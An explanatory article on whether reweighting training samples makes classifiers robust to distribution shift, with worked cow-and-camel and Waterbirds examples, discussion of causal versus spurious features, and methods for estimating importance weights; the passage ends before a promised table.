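# Does reweighting training samples make a classifier robust to distribution shift, or only more accurate on the target?

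## What reweighting does and what "robust" can mean

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others when training a classifier (a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list). People use it when the data they have differ from the data the classifier will meet. For example, researchers running a wildlife survey may have mostly daytime photographs but want to use their classifier on cameras that also work at night, so they give the few night photographs extra weight. If this works, accuracy on the new cameras goes up. That accuracy figure alone usually can't show whether the classifier has also become robust, meaning that it would keep its accuracy across a stated range of conditions and not only on those cameras.

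### The weighted loss

The source distribution, $p$, is the one the training examples come from. The target distribution, $q$, is the one on which someone will score the model. Each example has an input $x$ and a label $y$, and a loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on it. Unweighted training, also known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest plain average loss over the $n$ training examples. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight first:

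$$\hat{L}_w(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

When every $w_i$ equals 1, this is ERM. Sampling examples with probability proportional to $w_i$ and taking the unweighted average of their losses has the same effect in expectation, so resampling also counts as reweighting.

The standard weight is the importance weight, the ratio of an example's probability under the target to its probability under the source. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, write out why it works, and the argument takes two lines:

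$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\right] = \int \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

$$= \int \ell(\theta;x,y)\,q(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]$$

The $p$ cancels, so the weighted average over source data equals the average over the target. Suppose 90% of the survey's photographs show daytime and 10% show night, while the new cameras' photographs are split evenly. The weights are then 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for day and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for night. A model that misclassifies 2% of day images and 20% of night images has a source error of 3.8%. Its weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% plus 0.1 × 5 × 20%, or 11%, which is its error on the new cameras.

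The cancellation works only if $p$ is above zero wherever $q$ is. If the survey has no night photographs, reweighting the other photographs cannot replace them. In practice, the ratio is also unknown and must be estimated.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied this ratio to the case where only the inputs change in frequency. When the model family can't express the true relation between input and output, the density ratio is the best weight in the limit of large samples. When the family can express it, uniform weights are best, and reweighting gains nothing. Byrd and Lipton illustrate the first case with a straight line fitted to data from a curve. The line can't fit the whole curve, and the weights determine where its errors are largest. The classical case for reweighting is therefore that it moves errors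 from places that matter more to places that matter less. A large neural network that fits every training example has no training errors to move, so weights may have no effect on it.

### Three kinds of shift

The wildlife cameras are a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Night images become more common, but the probability that a given image shows a fox doesn't change. So the importance weight reduces to $q(x)/p(x)$.

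In label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, more of a doctor's patients have flu in January than in June, but flu causes the same symptoms in both months. A patient with a cough is therefore more likely to have flu in January. This is not covariate shift, because the probability of the label given the input changes. The weight for label shift is $q(y)/p(y)$.

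Another kind of shift changes the correlation between a feature and the label. For example, cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass and camels mostly on sand, but the target has plenty of cows on sand. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by splitting the input into a group feature $a$ (here the background) and everything else. It assumes that the distribution of the rest, given the label and the background, stays the same, while the frequency of each label with each background can change freely. The importance weight then reduces to $w(a,y) = q(a,y)/p(a,y)$, one number for each pairing of background and animal.

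The practical difference lies in what the best prediction for the target looks like. Cheng and colleagues compare the log-odds of the label (the logarithm of the probability of one label divided by that of the other) under the two distributions. In the notation used here,

$$\operatorname{logit} q(y{=}1\mid x) - \operatorname{logit} p(y{=}1\mid x) = \log w(a,1) - \log w(a,0)$$

This difference is zero under covariate shift and constant under label shift. When the correlation changes, the difference depends on the background. The best classifier for such a target therefore treats the background differently from the best classifier for the source, but does not necessarily ignore it.

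### Core and spurious features

Most people would call the cow's shape a real feature and the grass a spurious one. Making that distinction precise requires a set of distributions $\mathcal{Q}$ that the model is meant to handle. A core feature is one whose relation to the label holds in every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. A spurious feature predicts the label in some of them, but its relation to the label is absent or reversed in others.

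*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that researchers often refer to spurious features without a formal definition. It gives the usual intuition, that these features are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 of the papers, was that it fails to generalise to unseen data. The papers rarely specify which unseen data. This matters because every correlation fails under some distribution, so if unseen data included all possible data, every feature would be spurious.

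The same feature can be core or spurious depending on $\mathcal{Q}$. Bell and Wang discuss a model for detecting pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in a slightly different position at each hospital, and to use it as a clue to how common the disease was there. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only future scans from the same three hospitals, with the same practices and disease rates, the token's relation to the label holds and the token is a core feature. If $\mathcal{Q}$ also includes a fourth hospital whose technicians put the token somewhere else, the token is spurious.

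A metal token might also be called spurious because it has nothing to do with lungs, even if it never misleads anybody. Bell and Wang count relevance to the task as a separate ground for calling a feature spurious, and 104 papers invoke it. This is a reasonable concern, but it is different from a lack of robustness, and accuracy figures can't show whether a feature is relevant. Using context is also not always a fault. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces an image benchmark for this problem, points out that humans use context too.

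*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that spurious features can cause trouble even under covariate shift alone. It compares the training data with an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious factor appears equally often. If the training data cover every input in the ideal distribution, covariate shift alone does not harm the features that an ideal learner would extract, but it can if some inputs are missing. For example, leaving pictures of cows on sand out of the training set is only covariate shift, because it changes how often inputs appear and not how they are labelled. But a learner that has never seen a cow on sand has no evidence for separating "cow" from "grass". Importance weights don't help here, because $p$ is zero for the pictures that would provide that evidence.

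### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The benchmark that researchers use most for these questions is a controlled version of the cow problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is the type of bird: waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) or landbird. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of each type appears on the matching background and 5% on the other. A group is all the examples that share a label and a background, which gives four groups over 4,795 training images:

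| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives the counts in this arrangement, which fits the 95/5 construction and Sagawa and colleagues' statement that waterbirds on land are the smallest group. Other sources may attach the counts to the wrong groups. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) assigns the 3,498 images to waterbirds on water.

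*HSFM* (2026), a paper on training classifiers for such data, calls the bird the core feature and the background the spurious one, as most work on the benchmark does. This distinction follows from choosing a $\mathcal{Q}$ that includes mallards in bamboo forests. In ordinary wildlife photographs, the background would be a decent clue to the kind of bird.

Average accuracy hides the problem almost completely. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points on data with the same proportions. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

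$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_g \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

Sagawa and colleagues' unweighted model had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. To see how much of such a gap comes from the background, Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same kind of network, also unweighted, on versions of the data that varied the correlation between bird type and background. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% with backgrounds split evenly within each type of bird, 73.8% with the usual 95% match, and 38.4% with a perfect match, which left the two small groups without training examples.

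Papers compute average accuracy on Waterbirds differently. The test set, unlike the training set, has each type of bird equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions, while Roder and Schweighofer take plain accuracy over the test images, so their averages for unweighted training, 97.3% and 93.6%, are not comparable. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem but depends heavily on how the network was trained, so a gain over the unweighted (ERM) baseline means little unless the baseline comes from the same setup. For unweighted training, Roder and Schweighofer got a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 70.8%. Sagawa and colleagues' figure fell from 60.0% to 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data.

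### More accurate on a target, or robust to a set of shifts

Besides checking fairness to small groups, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy the model can have on any mixture of the four groups. This is because accuracy on a mixture is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, and an average can't fall below its smallest term. Sagawa and colleagues use exactly these mixtures as their $\mathcal{Q}$. Worst-group accuracy therefore supports a claim of robustness to changes in how often each bird appears on each background, but it doesn't measure accuracy on new backgrounds such as snow.

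A reweighted model is more accurate on the target if its $\text{Acc}_q$ is higher than the unweighted model's. Robustness to a stated set of shifts depends instead on the minimum of $\text{Acc}_Q$ over every $Q$ in that set. Training on a weighted loss optimises for a single distribution because, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, minimising a loss with weights $w$ on source data amounts to minimising the unweighted loss on one distribution, proportional to $wp$.

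A good choice of weights can cover the whole set if the loss is convex, which broadly means it has a single valley. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for such losses, some weighting has the most robust model among its solutions. The guarantee fails for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. In a counterexample with two data points, every weighting leads to a model whose loss on the worse point is 1.0, although a compromise model with a worst loss of 0.6 exists.

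A classifier can even score higher on the target while being much less robust. For example, if 90% of each type of bird in the target stands on the "wrong" background, a classifier that ignores the bird and calls everything on land a waterbird and everything on water a landbird scores 90%. A classifier that recognises the bird and is right 85% of the time in every group scores 85%. But the first classifier's worst-group accuracy is 0%, because it is wrong about every bird on its usual background, while the second's is still 85%.

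The smaller the worst group's share of the target, the less a target score limits the error on that group. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the target and the overall error is $e$, the error within that group is at most $e/s$. On a target with four equal groups, an overall error of 5% means that no group has an error above 20%. In the example just given, the birds in their usual places make up 10% of the target, so with an overall error of 10% the classifier could misclassify all of them. The target score sets no limit on the error for a group that the target doesn't contain.

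## How reweighting can remove a spurious feature or reward it

Reweighting trains a classifier to fit the weighted data, whether it does so with core or spurious features. The weights can make a spurious feature less predictive of the label, more predictive, or predictive in the opposite direction. Two examples small enough to work out by hand show when each happens.

In both, a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photographs, half of which show cows and half camels. The core feature is the animal's shape, which points to the right animal in 80% of the photographs. The spurious feature is the background, which agrees with the label when a cow stands on grass or a camel on sand. For each animal, the shape is equally reliable on both backgrounds. (In technical terms, the two features are independent given the label.)

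### When the correlation changes

Suppose the background agrees with the label in 95% of the source photographs. There are four types of photograph, and the weights change how much each type counts:

| Shape points to | Background points to | Share of source | Share after weighting to 50% agreement | Share after weighting to 5% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right animal | Right animal | 76% | 40% | 4% |
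| Right animal | Wrong animal | 4% | 40% | 76% |
| Wrong animal | Right animal | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong animal | Wrong animal | 1% | 10% | 19% |

When shape and background disagree in the source, the background predicts the correct label far more often (19% of all photographs, against 4% for shape). The best classifier for the source therefore uses the background and is 95% accurate there.

If the background agrees with the label half the time in the target, the importance weights are 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.526 for photographs where it agrees and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for those where it doesn't. After weighting, the background carries no information about the animal, so the best classifier uses the shape. Target accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and accuracy on the source falls by 15 points. The classifier would also be 80% accurate at any other agreement rate, because the shape predicts the label equally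 well on both backgrounds.

In another target, the background agrees with the label only 5% of the time, so nearly all cows stand on sand. Some benchmarks deliberately invert the training correlation this way. The weights are 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 for samples whose background agrees with the label and 0.95/0.05 = 19 for the rest. The background again predicts the label well, but in reverse, so the best classifier calls everything on grass a camel and everything on sand a cow. Target accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, while source accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

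| Best classifier for | Accuracy at 95% agreement | At 50% | At 5% | Lowest at any agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (unweighted) | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Target with 50% agreement | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Target with 5% agreement | 5% | 50% | 95% | 0% |

The classifier that gained 30 points is robust to changes in the correlation, unlike the one that gained 90. The weights are correct in both cases, and each classifier is the best one for its target. Measuring accuracy at several agreement rates would show the difference in robustness.

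The log-odds formula that Cheng and colleagues derived for this kind of shift gives the effect of the weights on a single photograph. In the source, grass adds log 19 ≈ 2.94 to the log-odds of "cow" and a cow's shape adds log 4 ≈ 1.39, so a photograph with both has log-odds of 4.33. Weighting to 50% agreement shifts the log-odds of every photograph with grass by log(0.526/10) ≈ −2.94, which exactly cancels the contribution of the grass and leaves the 1.39 from the shape. Weighting to 5% agreement shifts them by log(0.053/19) ≈ −5.89, twice as much. The log-odds fall to −1.56, and the best classifier predicts "camel" even though both features pointed to a cow in the source.

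The best classifier follows the shape in every case as long as agreement in the target lies between 20% and 80%, because the background then contributes less to the log-odds than the shape's 1.39. With 30% agreement, for example, it still scores 80% everywhere. Its probabilities do depend on the background, though, so a change in the correlation would still affect someone who uses them for more than picking the likelier animal.

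*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found the same pattern in medical data as the 5% target showed. The study added artificial spurious correlations to its data and flipped them in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, the model trained without weights relied on it completely and did worse than chance in the test environment. A comparison model with access to that environment's own correlation had exceptionally high accuracy, but it also relied completely on the spurious correlation and, according to the study, "would thus transfer very poorly". The comparison model didn't use importance weights either, but accurate weights for a flipped target reward the same reliance on the correlation.

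### When only the inputs change in frequency

Reweighting can also reward a spurious feature under covariate shift, where the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Suppose the cameras also work at night. By day, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. At night, grass and sand look so alike that the apparent background agrees only 50% of the time, while the shape still indicates the right animal in 80% of photographs. Daytime photographs make up 20% of the source and 90% of the target, so the weights are 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for day and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 for night.

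A model that can use only one of the two features does better with the shape in the source, where the shape gives 80% accuracy and the background gives 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%. In the target, the background gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, so reweighting makes the model switch from the shape, the core feature, to the background, the spurious one. Target accuracy rises from 80% to 90.5%, but accuracy at night falls from 80% to 50%, no better than guessing, and source accuracy falls from 80% to 59%.

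A model that has both features and the time of day can follow the background by day and the shape at night. This rule is the best one for both the source, where it scores 83%, and the target, where it scores 93.5%. Reweighting doesn't change it, because the model already makes the best possible prediction for every input, however much each input counts. The one-feature model has to use the same rule day and night, so the weights determine whether that rule suits day or night. This difference is an example of Shimodaira's result.

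A model class can be too limited even if it has more than one feature. A model that uses shape and background but not time of day makes the same switch as the one-feature model. Leaving out the time of day turns this example from a covariate shift into a changed correlation. Among photographs with the same shape and background, the probability of "cow" changes between source and target, because the background's overall reliability goes from 59% to 90.5%. Whether a shift counts as covariate shift therefore depends on the model's inputs.

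Having all three inputs isn't enough either if the model can't use one input to change how much another counts. Logistic regression adds up a separate score for each input, so it can't give the background more weight than the shape by day and less at night, and it makes the same switch.

The full model still relies on the spurious feature, the background, for every daytime photograph. Its accuracy can't fall below 80% on any mixture of day and night photographs, so it is robust to changes in that mixture. But if cows appeared on sand in daytime photographs, it would fail as badly as the unweighted model in the first example.

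### Spurious features from missing inputs

The full model could learn the right rule for night because the source had plenty of night photographs. When some inputs are missing entirely from the training data, like the cows on sand in Zhou and colleagues' analysis, the model may learn features that merely happened to accompany the core features, or it may fail to learn some of the core features.

Zhou and colleagues produced both failures in an artificial task. A small recurrent network read a string of three to six chunks, each made of random letters with a number from 1 to 10 on either side. A chunk's value is its second number minus its first, or zero if that is negative, and the correct answer is the last digit of the chunks' total value. In one version, every training string also contained a chunk marked by a special run of letters, and that chunk's value alone equalled the answer. The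 network scored 100% on new strings with the marked chunk and 10.3% on strings without this pattern, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

In the other version, the last chunk's second number was always larger than its first. The network scored 99.9% on strings with this pattern and 14.7% on strings without it, so it had failed to apply the rule for that chunk.

The rule for the correct answer was the same in training and testing, so both were pure covariate shifts. As with the missing cows, importance weights couldn't have helped. Even full coverage of the inputs doesn't guarantee that a real network trained on a finite sample will be robust, because the theory describes an ideal learner. Zhou and colleagues say they don't study how ordinary training would arrive at the same features.

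Reweighting can also fail when the right examples are present but weights apply only to whole groups. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, restated here with cows and camels. In group A, every animal on grass is a cow, while sand has equal numbers of both animals. In group B, every animal on sand is a camel, while grass has equal numbers of both. Giving group B more weight weakens the link between grass and cows, because group B contains the camels on grass, but it also strengthens the link between sand and camels. If each group has as many photographs on grass as on sand, 75% of the photographs in each group show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so no weighting of whole groups can lower that share.

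They found the same problem with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious feature is gender. Unweighted training gave a worst-group accuracy of 40.1%. Sampling the four combinations of hair colour and gender equally often raised it to 86.8%. But when they sorted the training data into two groups that mixed these combinations, sampling the groups equally often gave only 44.2%. A method that also weighted individual examples within the mixed groups reached about 83%.

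### The case for using whatever predicts the target

A classifier that ignored the background would score 80% on every target above. That is 15 points below the best possible score when 5% of backgrounds agree, and 13.5 points below it in the mostly daytime target. People disagree about whether to give up those points. Some hold that a feature that predicts the label in the target is useful there, whether or not it predicts the label elsewhere. Others want the classifier to rely only on relations that will still hold after later changes.

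*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) is the largest test that favours using every available feature. It covers 16 classification tasks based on tables of personal data, in areas such as health, employment and education. The data for each task has natural domains, which are subsets with different distributions. Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features by their causal relation to the label. A "causal" feature almost certainly influences the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences the feature. An "arguably causal" feature may influence the label, and an "anti-causal" feature is a consequence of it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status, while the anti-causal ones included high blood pressure and stroke.

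They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, 42,000 models in all for the main results, and chose the best by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. The models limited to causal features didn't do better in the new domains in any of the 16 tasks, though they should have if causal relations are more stable. Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within error bars. In seven tasks their accuracy also changed significantly less between domains. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domains in all five tasks that had such features. In the eight tasks where they could run special-purpose causal training methods, those methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

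This is strong evidence against a general rule of discarding non-causal features from tables like these. It is weaker evidence about whether causal relations are stable, because the causal sets were often tiny. In two intensive-care tasks they had 5 features out of 7,491. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label, and the accuracy of such a model depends on how common that label is. Nastl and Hardt also checked 500 random subsets of features for each task. Only a few subsets significantly beat the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Dropping the feature for the skill being tested helped in that task, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

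Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all the features might work so well because, if all domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best possible classifier for one is also the best for the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, as with day and night above, and the model is flexible enough to get close to the best classifier. It isn't true if the weights also depend on the label, since the weights 0.053 and 19 are both positive but reverse the best classifier.

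Labelled examples from the target strengthen the case for using correlations specific to it. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, point out that with such examples, a model has to be judged against one trained directly on the target, and that guarding against a worst case may hurt accuracy there. Their example is predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom's relation to the disease changes between the populations, while another's may not. A model that uses only the causes of the disease is safe in both, but if the second symptom is stable, leaving it out wastes information.

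Labelled target examples can help decide whether to include that symptom. Kostin and colleagues show, for linear regression with squared error, that the number of target examples needed to pick the better of two candidate models roughly doubles when the difference between their target errors halves. With too few target examples, no method can reliably tell which candidate is better, even with unlimited source data.

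### The case for invariance

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) argues, in reply to Nastl and Hardt, that their tasks contained little of the shift that causal features are meant to guard against. It re-examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many of the features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income-prediction task, were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. In the terms used here, those non-causal features were core features for these domains, so there was no reason to expect a model that used them to do worse.

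Machlanski and colleagues ran a simulation much like the first example above. They generated an outcome from one causal feature and several non-causal ones, and trained linear regressions with and without the non-causal features. The model with all features predicted better when the non-causal relations stayed the same in the test data, but the model with only the causal feature predicted better when those relations reversed. This confirms the logic but can't show how often such reversals happen.

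They argue that the "causal" features were unstable because Nastl and Hardt either misclassified them or lacked data on other variables that influence the label. That may well be right, but it makes the advice to use causal features harder to follow, since Nastl and Hardt had consulted the research on each task and still ended up with unstable ones.

The same objection extends to many benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that unweighted training often wins on popular tests of robustness because the tests don't include harmful changes in spurious correlations. If they are right, these wins are weak evidence of how unweighted training would perform under such a change.

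Some evidence comes from real data in which the non-causal relations no longer held. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted the activity of genes from that of other genes, using experiments that intervened on particular genes. In its harder problems, the experiments intervened on genes that were strongly correlated with the target gene but didn't influence it. There, a model restricted to features with a stable relation to the target made less severe errors than one fitted to all the pooled data. The study chose these problems because they had such interventions, so the results show that invariance can help but not how often it does.

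Deploying the classifier can itself break the correlation. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education predicts it only because both depend on social background. If the bank rewards education, applicants have a reason to get more of it, which gets them the loan without making them more likely to repay. If the bank rewards income instead, applicants who raise their income also become more likely to repay.

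Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier using only causal features can make no errors once people have adapted, if unobserved factors matter only for a limited range of applicants and everyone in this range is able to move out of it. Without those conditions, there is again a trade-off between the harm from unstable features and the information lost by leaving them out. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how large either effect is for a real bank.

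### What each side has to assume

Someone who uses a spurious feature because it holds in the target must assume it will keep holding, at least to some degree. In the mostly daytime target, for example, the one-feature model that follows the background beats the one that follows the shape as long as at least two thirds of the photographs are taken by day. The share of night photographs could therefore more than triple, from 10% to just under 33%, before switching to the background became a mistake.

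The classifier that reverses the background has a larger advantage on its target, but its accuracy could also fall much further. If agreement has probability $\pi$ of returning from 5% to the source's 95%, the classifier's expected accuracy is $95(1-\pi) + 5\pi = 95 - 90\pi$ per cent, which exceeds the shape's 80% only if $\pi$ is below one in six. Someone who can't tolerate a period at 5% accuracy would want $\pi$ to be much smaller than that.

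Insisting on invariance means assuming that the core relation will hold. The theory that Nastl and Hardt tested guarantees that a model based on the label's causes has the lowest worst-case error, but only if the data include all of those causes and later shifts don't change their effect on the label. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists rarely expect effects to be so stable, and give the example of smaller classes, which may improve results in Tennessee but do much less in California. Invariance also helps only if the later shifts are large. In the first example, shape predicts the label better than background only once the background's agreement with the label has fallen from 95% to below 80%. If the drop were smaller, a classifier that ignored the background would be less accurate both before and after the shift.

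## Choosing weights: matching the target or breaking the correlation

In the cow and camel example, weighting the photographs so that background and label agreed in 50% of them gave a robust classifier, and weighting them to 5% agreement gave a fragile one. Both sets of weights matched a target, but only the first removed the link between background and label. Matching a target therefore supports a claim of accuracy on that target, but not by itself a claim of robustness.

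Target-matching weights make the training data resemble a particular target. If the weights are accurate, the classifier should have a lower expected loss on that target. Correlation-breaking weights make a particular feature uninformative about the label in the training data, regardless of the target. The classifier's accuracy should then hold up when that feature's correlation with the label changes, though another classifier may well do better on any given target.

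### Estimating the density ratio

Under covariate shift, the target-matching weight is the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. Nobody can write down the density of wildlife photographs, but a classifier can estimate the ratio without either density. The user pools equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains this second classifier to tell which distribution each input came from. The best possible one gives an input the probability $c(x) = q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$ of coming from the target, so its odds equal the weight:

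$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Daytime photographs make up 20% of the source and 90% of the mostly daytime target above. With equal-sized samples from each, a daytime photograph has a probability of 0.9/(0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82 of coming from the target, or odds of 4.5. If the sample sizes differ, the user multiplies the odds by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

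The method uses no labels from the target, so it can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Take the target where the background matches the label in only 5% of photographs. Shape and background point to the same animal in 77% of source photographs but only 23% of target ones, so the method gives source photographs where they agree a weight of 0.23/0.77 ≈ 0.30 and the rest a weight of 0.77/0.23 ≈ 3.35. The weighted inputs then match the target's, but each kind of photograph keeps the mix of labels it had in the source. A classifier with both features would still predict from the background and be right on 5% of the target.

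A further difficulty with images is that estimating the ratio may be no easier than classification itself, so it also needs good features. The classifier is the obvious source, and Fang, Lu and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) that the ratio stays the same after any fixed, invertible transformation of the data. But using the classifier's features creates what they call a circular dependency, because only a reasonably good classifier produces features that preserve enough information, and training a good classifier for the target requires the weights.

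They first tried training a classifier on unweighted samples and estimating the ratio from its features. This was only slightly better than using no feature extractor, because the features were biased towards the source. In the cow example, features that represented little except the background would not show any change in the animals.

Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two tasks. All weights start at 1, and the classifier trains for a few epochs. After that, the algorithm pairs each small batch of training examples with a batch from a small validation set drawn from the target. With the classifier fixed, it chooses weights that make the training batch's features match those of the validation batch on average. It does this with kernel mean matching, which compares the averages of many nonlinear functions of the features. It then fixes the weights and updates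 the classifier.

A simpler version matches only the loss values. The weighted training loss then approximates the target loss for the current classifier, but many sets of weights can achieve this, so an individual weight doesn't estimate how much more common that example is in the target.

Estimates of the weights improve with more data, but *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) notes that no unbiased estimator is known. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the alternating method faster and extends it to other ways of estimating the ratio.

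### Overlap and effective sample size

The overlap condition requires $p$ to be above zero wherever $q$ is. Near-violations are more common than outright violations, and they produce a few very large weights. If the classifier that separates source from target is almost always right, its odds that an example comes from the target are close to zero for nearly all the source examples, and training will depend on the few that remain.

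The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

When all the weights are equal, the effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$. In the day and night example, 20% of the photographs have a weight of 4.5 and 80% have a weight of 0.125. The average weight is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 1, and the average squared weight is 0.2 × 20.25 + 0.8 × 0.0156 ≈ 4.06, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is n/4.06, or about 25% of n. A weighted average over 10,000 such photographs is about as noisy as a plain average over 2,460. The formula uses only the weights, so a high effective sample size doesn't mean that the weights are correct.

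Because of this noise, the exact ratio is usually not the best weight for a limited sample. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-Population Shifts*, work this out for linear regression on two groups that differ only in their intercept. Let $r_p$ be one group's share of the source, $r_q$ its share of the target, and $r$ its share after weighting. Setting $r = r_q$ minimises the bias, while leaving the data alone, $r = r_p$, minimises the variance. The expected error is lowest at

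$$r^* = \frac{r_q + \eta\, r_p}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,\delta^2\, r_p(1-r_p)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $d$ the number of features and $\delta$ the difference between the intercepts. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, so that the ratio gives it a weight of 10. With 49 features and $\sigma^2 = \delta^2$, the best weight is about 9.1 for 10,000 examples and about 5.4 for 1,000.

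For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues find good group weights by trial on held-out data. These weights generally gave higher average and worst-group accuracy than the standard weights, and helped most when the training set or its minority groups were small.

A method from 2026 builds the same caution into the weights. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, don't try to recover the density ratio. They choose some statistics $\Phi(x)$, such as the share of inputs in each tenth of a feature's range, and look for weights that give the source the same averages as the target. Many sets of weights do so, and the method picks the one closest to uniform, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The solution has the form

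$$w_i \propto \exp\big(\xi \cdot \Phi(x_i)\big)$$

with one number in $\xi$ to fit for each statistic, however many examples there are. It works only as well as the chosen statistics. For instance, if the source has values at −1 and 1 and the target at −2 and 2, their means already match, and the method would change nothing.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 292 covariate shifts, which they made by splitting three tabular datasets on one feature at a time. They then continued training a tree-based model on extra source data, with and without weights. Where the shift had raised the model's error by up to about 11 percentage points, continued training improved target performance by 10.7% with their weights, 8.5% with weights from a source-or-target classifier, and 9.3% with no weights. For the most harmful covariate shifts, all three improvements were between 24% and 25%. Most of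 the gain therefore came from the extra data, as Shimodaira's result would suggest for a flexible model. When they used a linear model that couldn't fit the data well, training without weights had almost no effect or reduced performance, while all the weighting methods helped substantially.

Labelled target data helped far more when the labels changed too. For the most harmful of those shifts, the entropic weights improved performance by 6.2% and uniform weights by 4.2%, while the same amount of labelled target data improved it by 49.7%.

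### Weights that break a correlation

Correlation-breaking weights need no information about the target, but they do need a value of the spurious feature $s$ for each training example. The source distribution factors into $p(x,y,s) = p(x \mid y,s)\,p(y,s)$. The aim is a distribution in which $y$ and $s$ are independent and everything else stays the same, which is $p(x \mid y,s)\,p(y)\,p(s)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the weight:

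$$w(y,s) = \frac{p(y)\,p(s)}{p(y,s)}$$

This is an importance weight for a hypothetical target distribution. The overlap condition now requires every label to occur with every value of the spurious feature in the training data, so no weights can help if all the training waterbirds are on water.

Many people use a simpler alternative that gives every group the same total weight. With $G$ groups, an example from a group of $n_g$ examples gets the weight $n/(G n_g)$. This also makes label and background independent, but it changes how common each label and each background is. On Waterbirds the two formulas give quite different weights:

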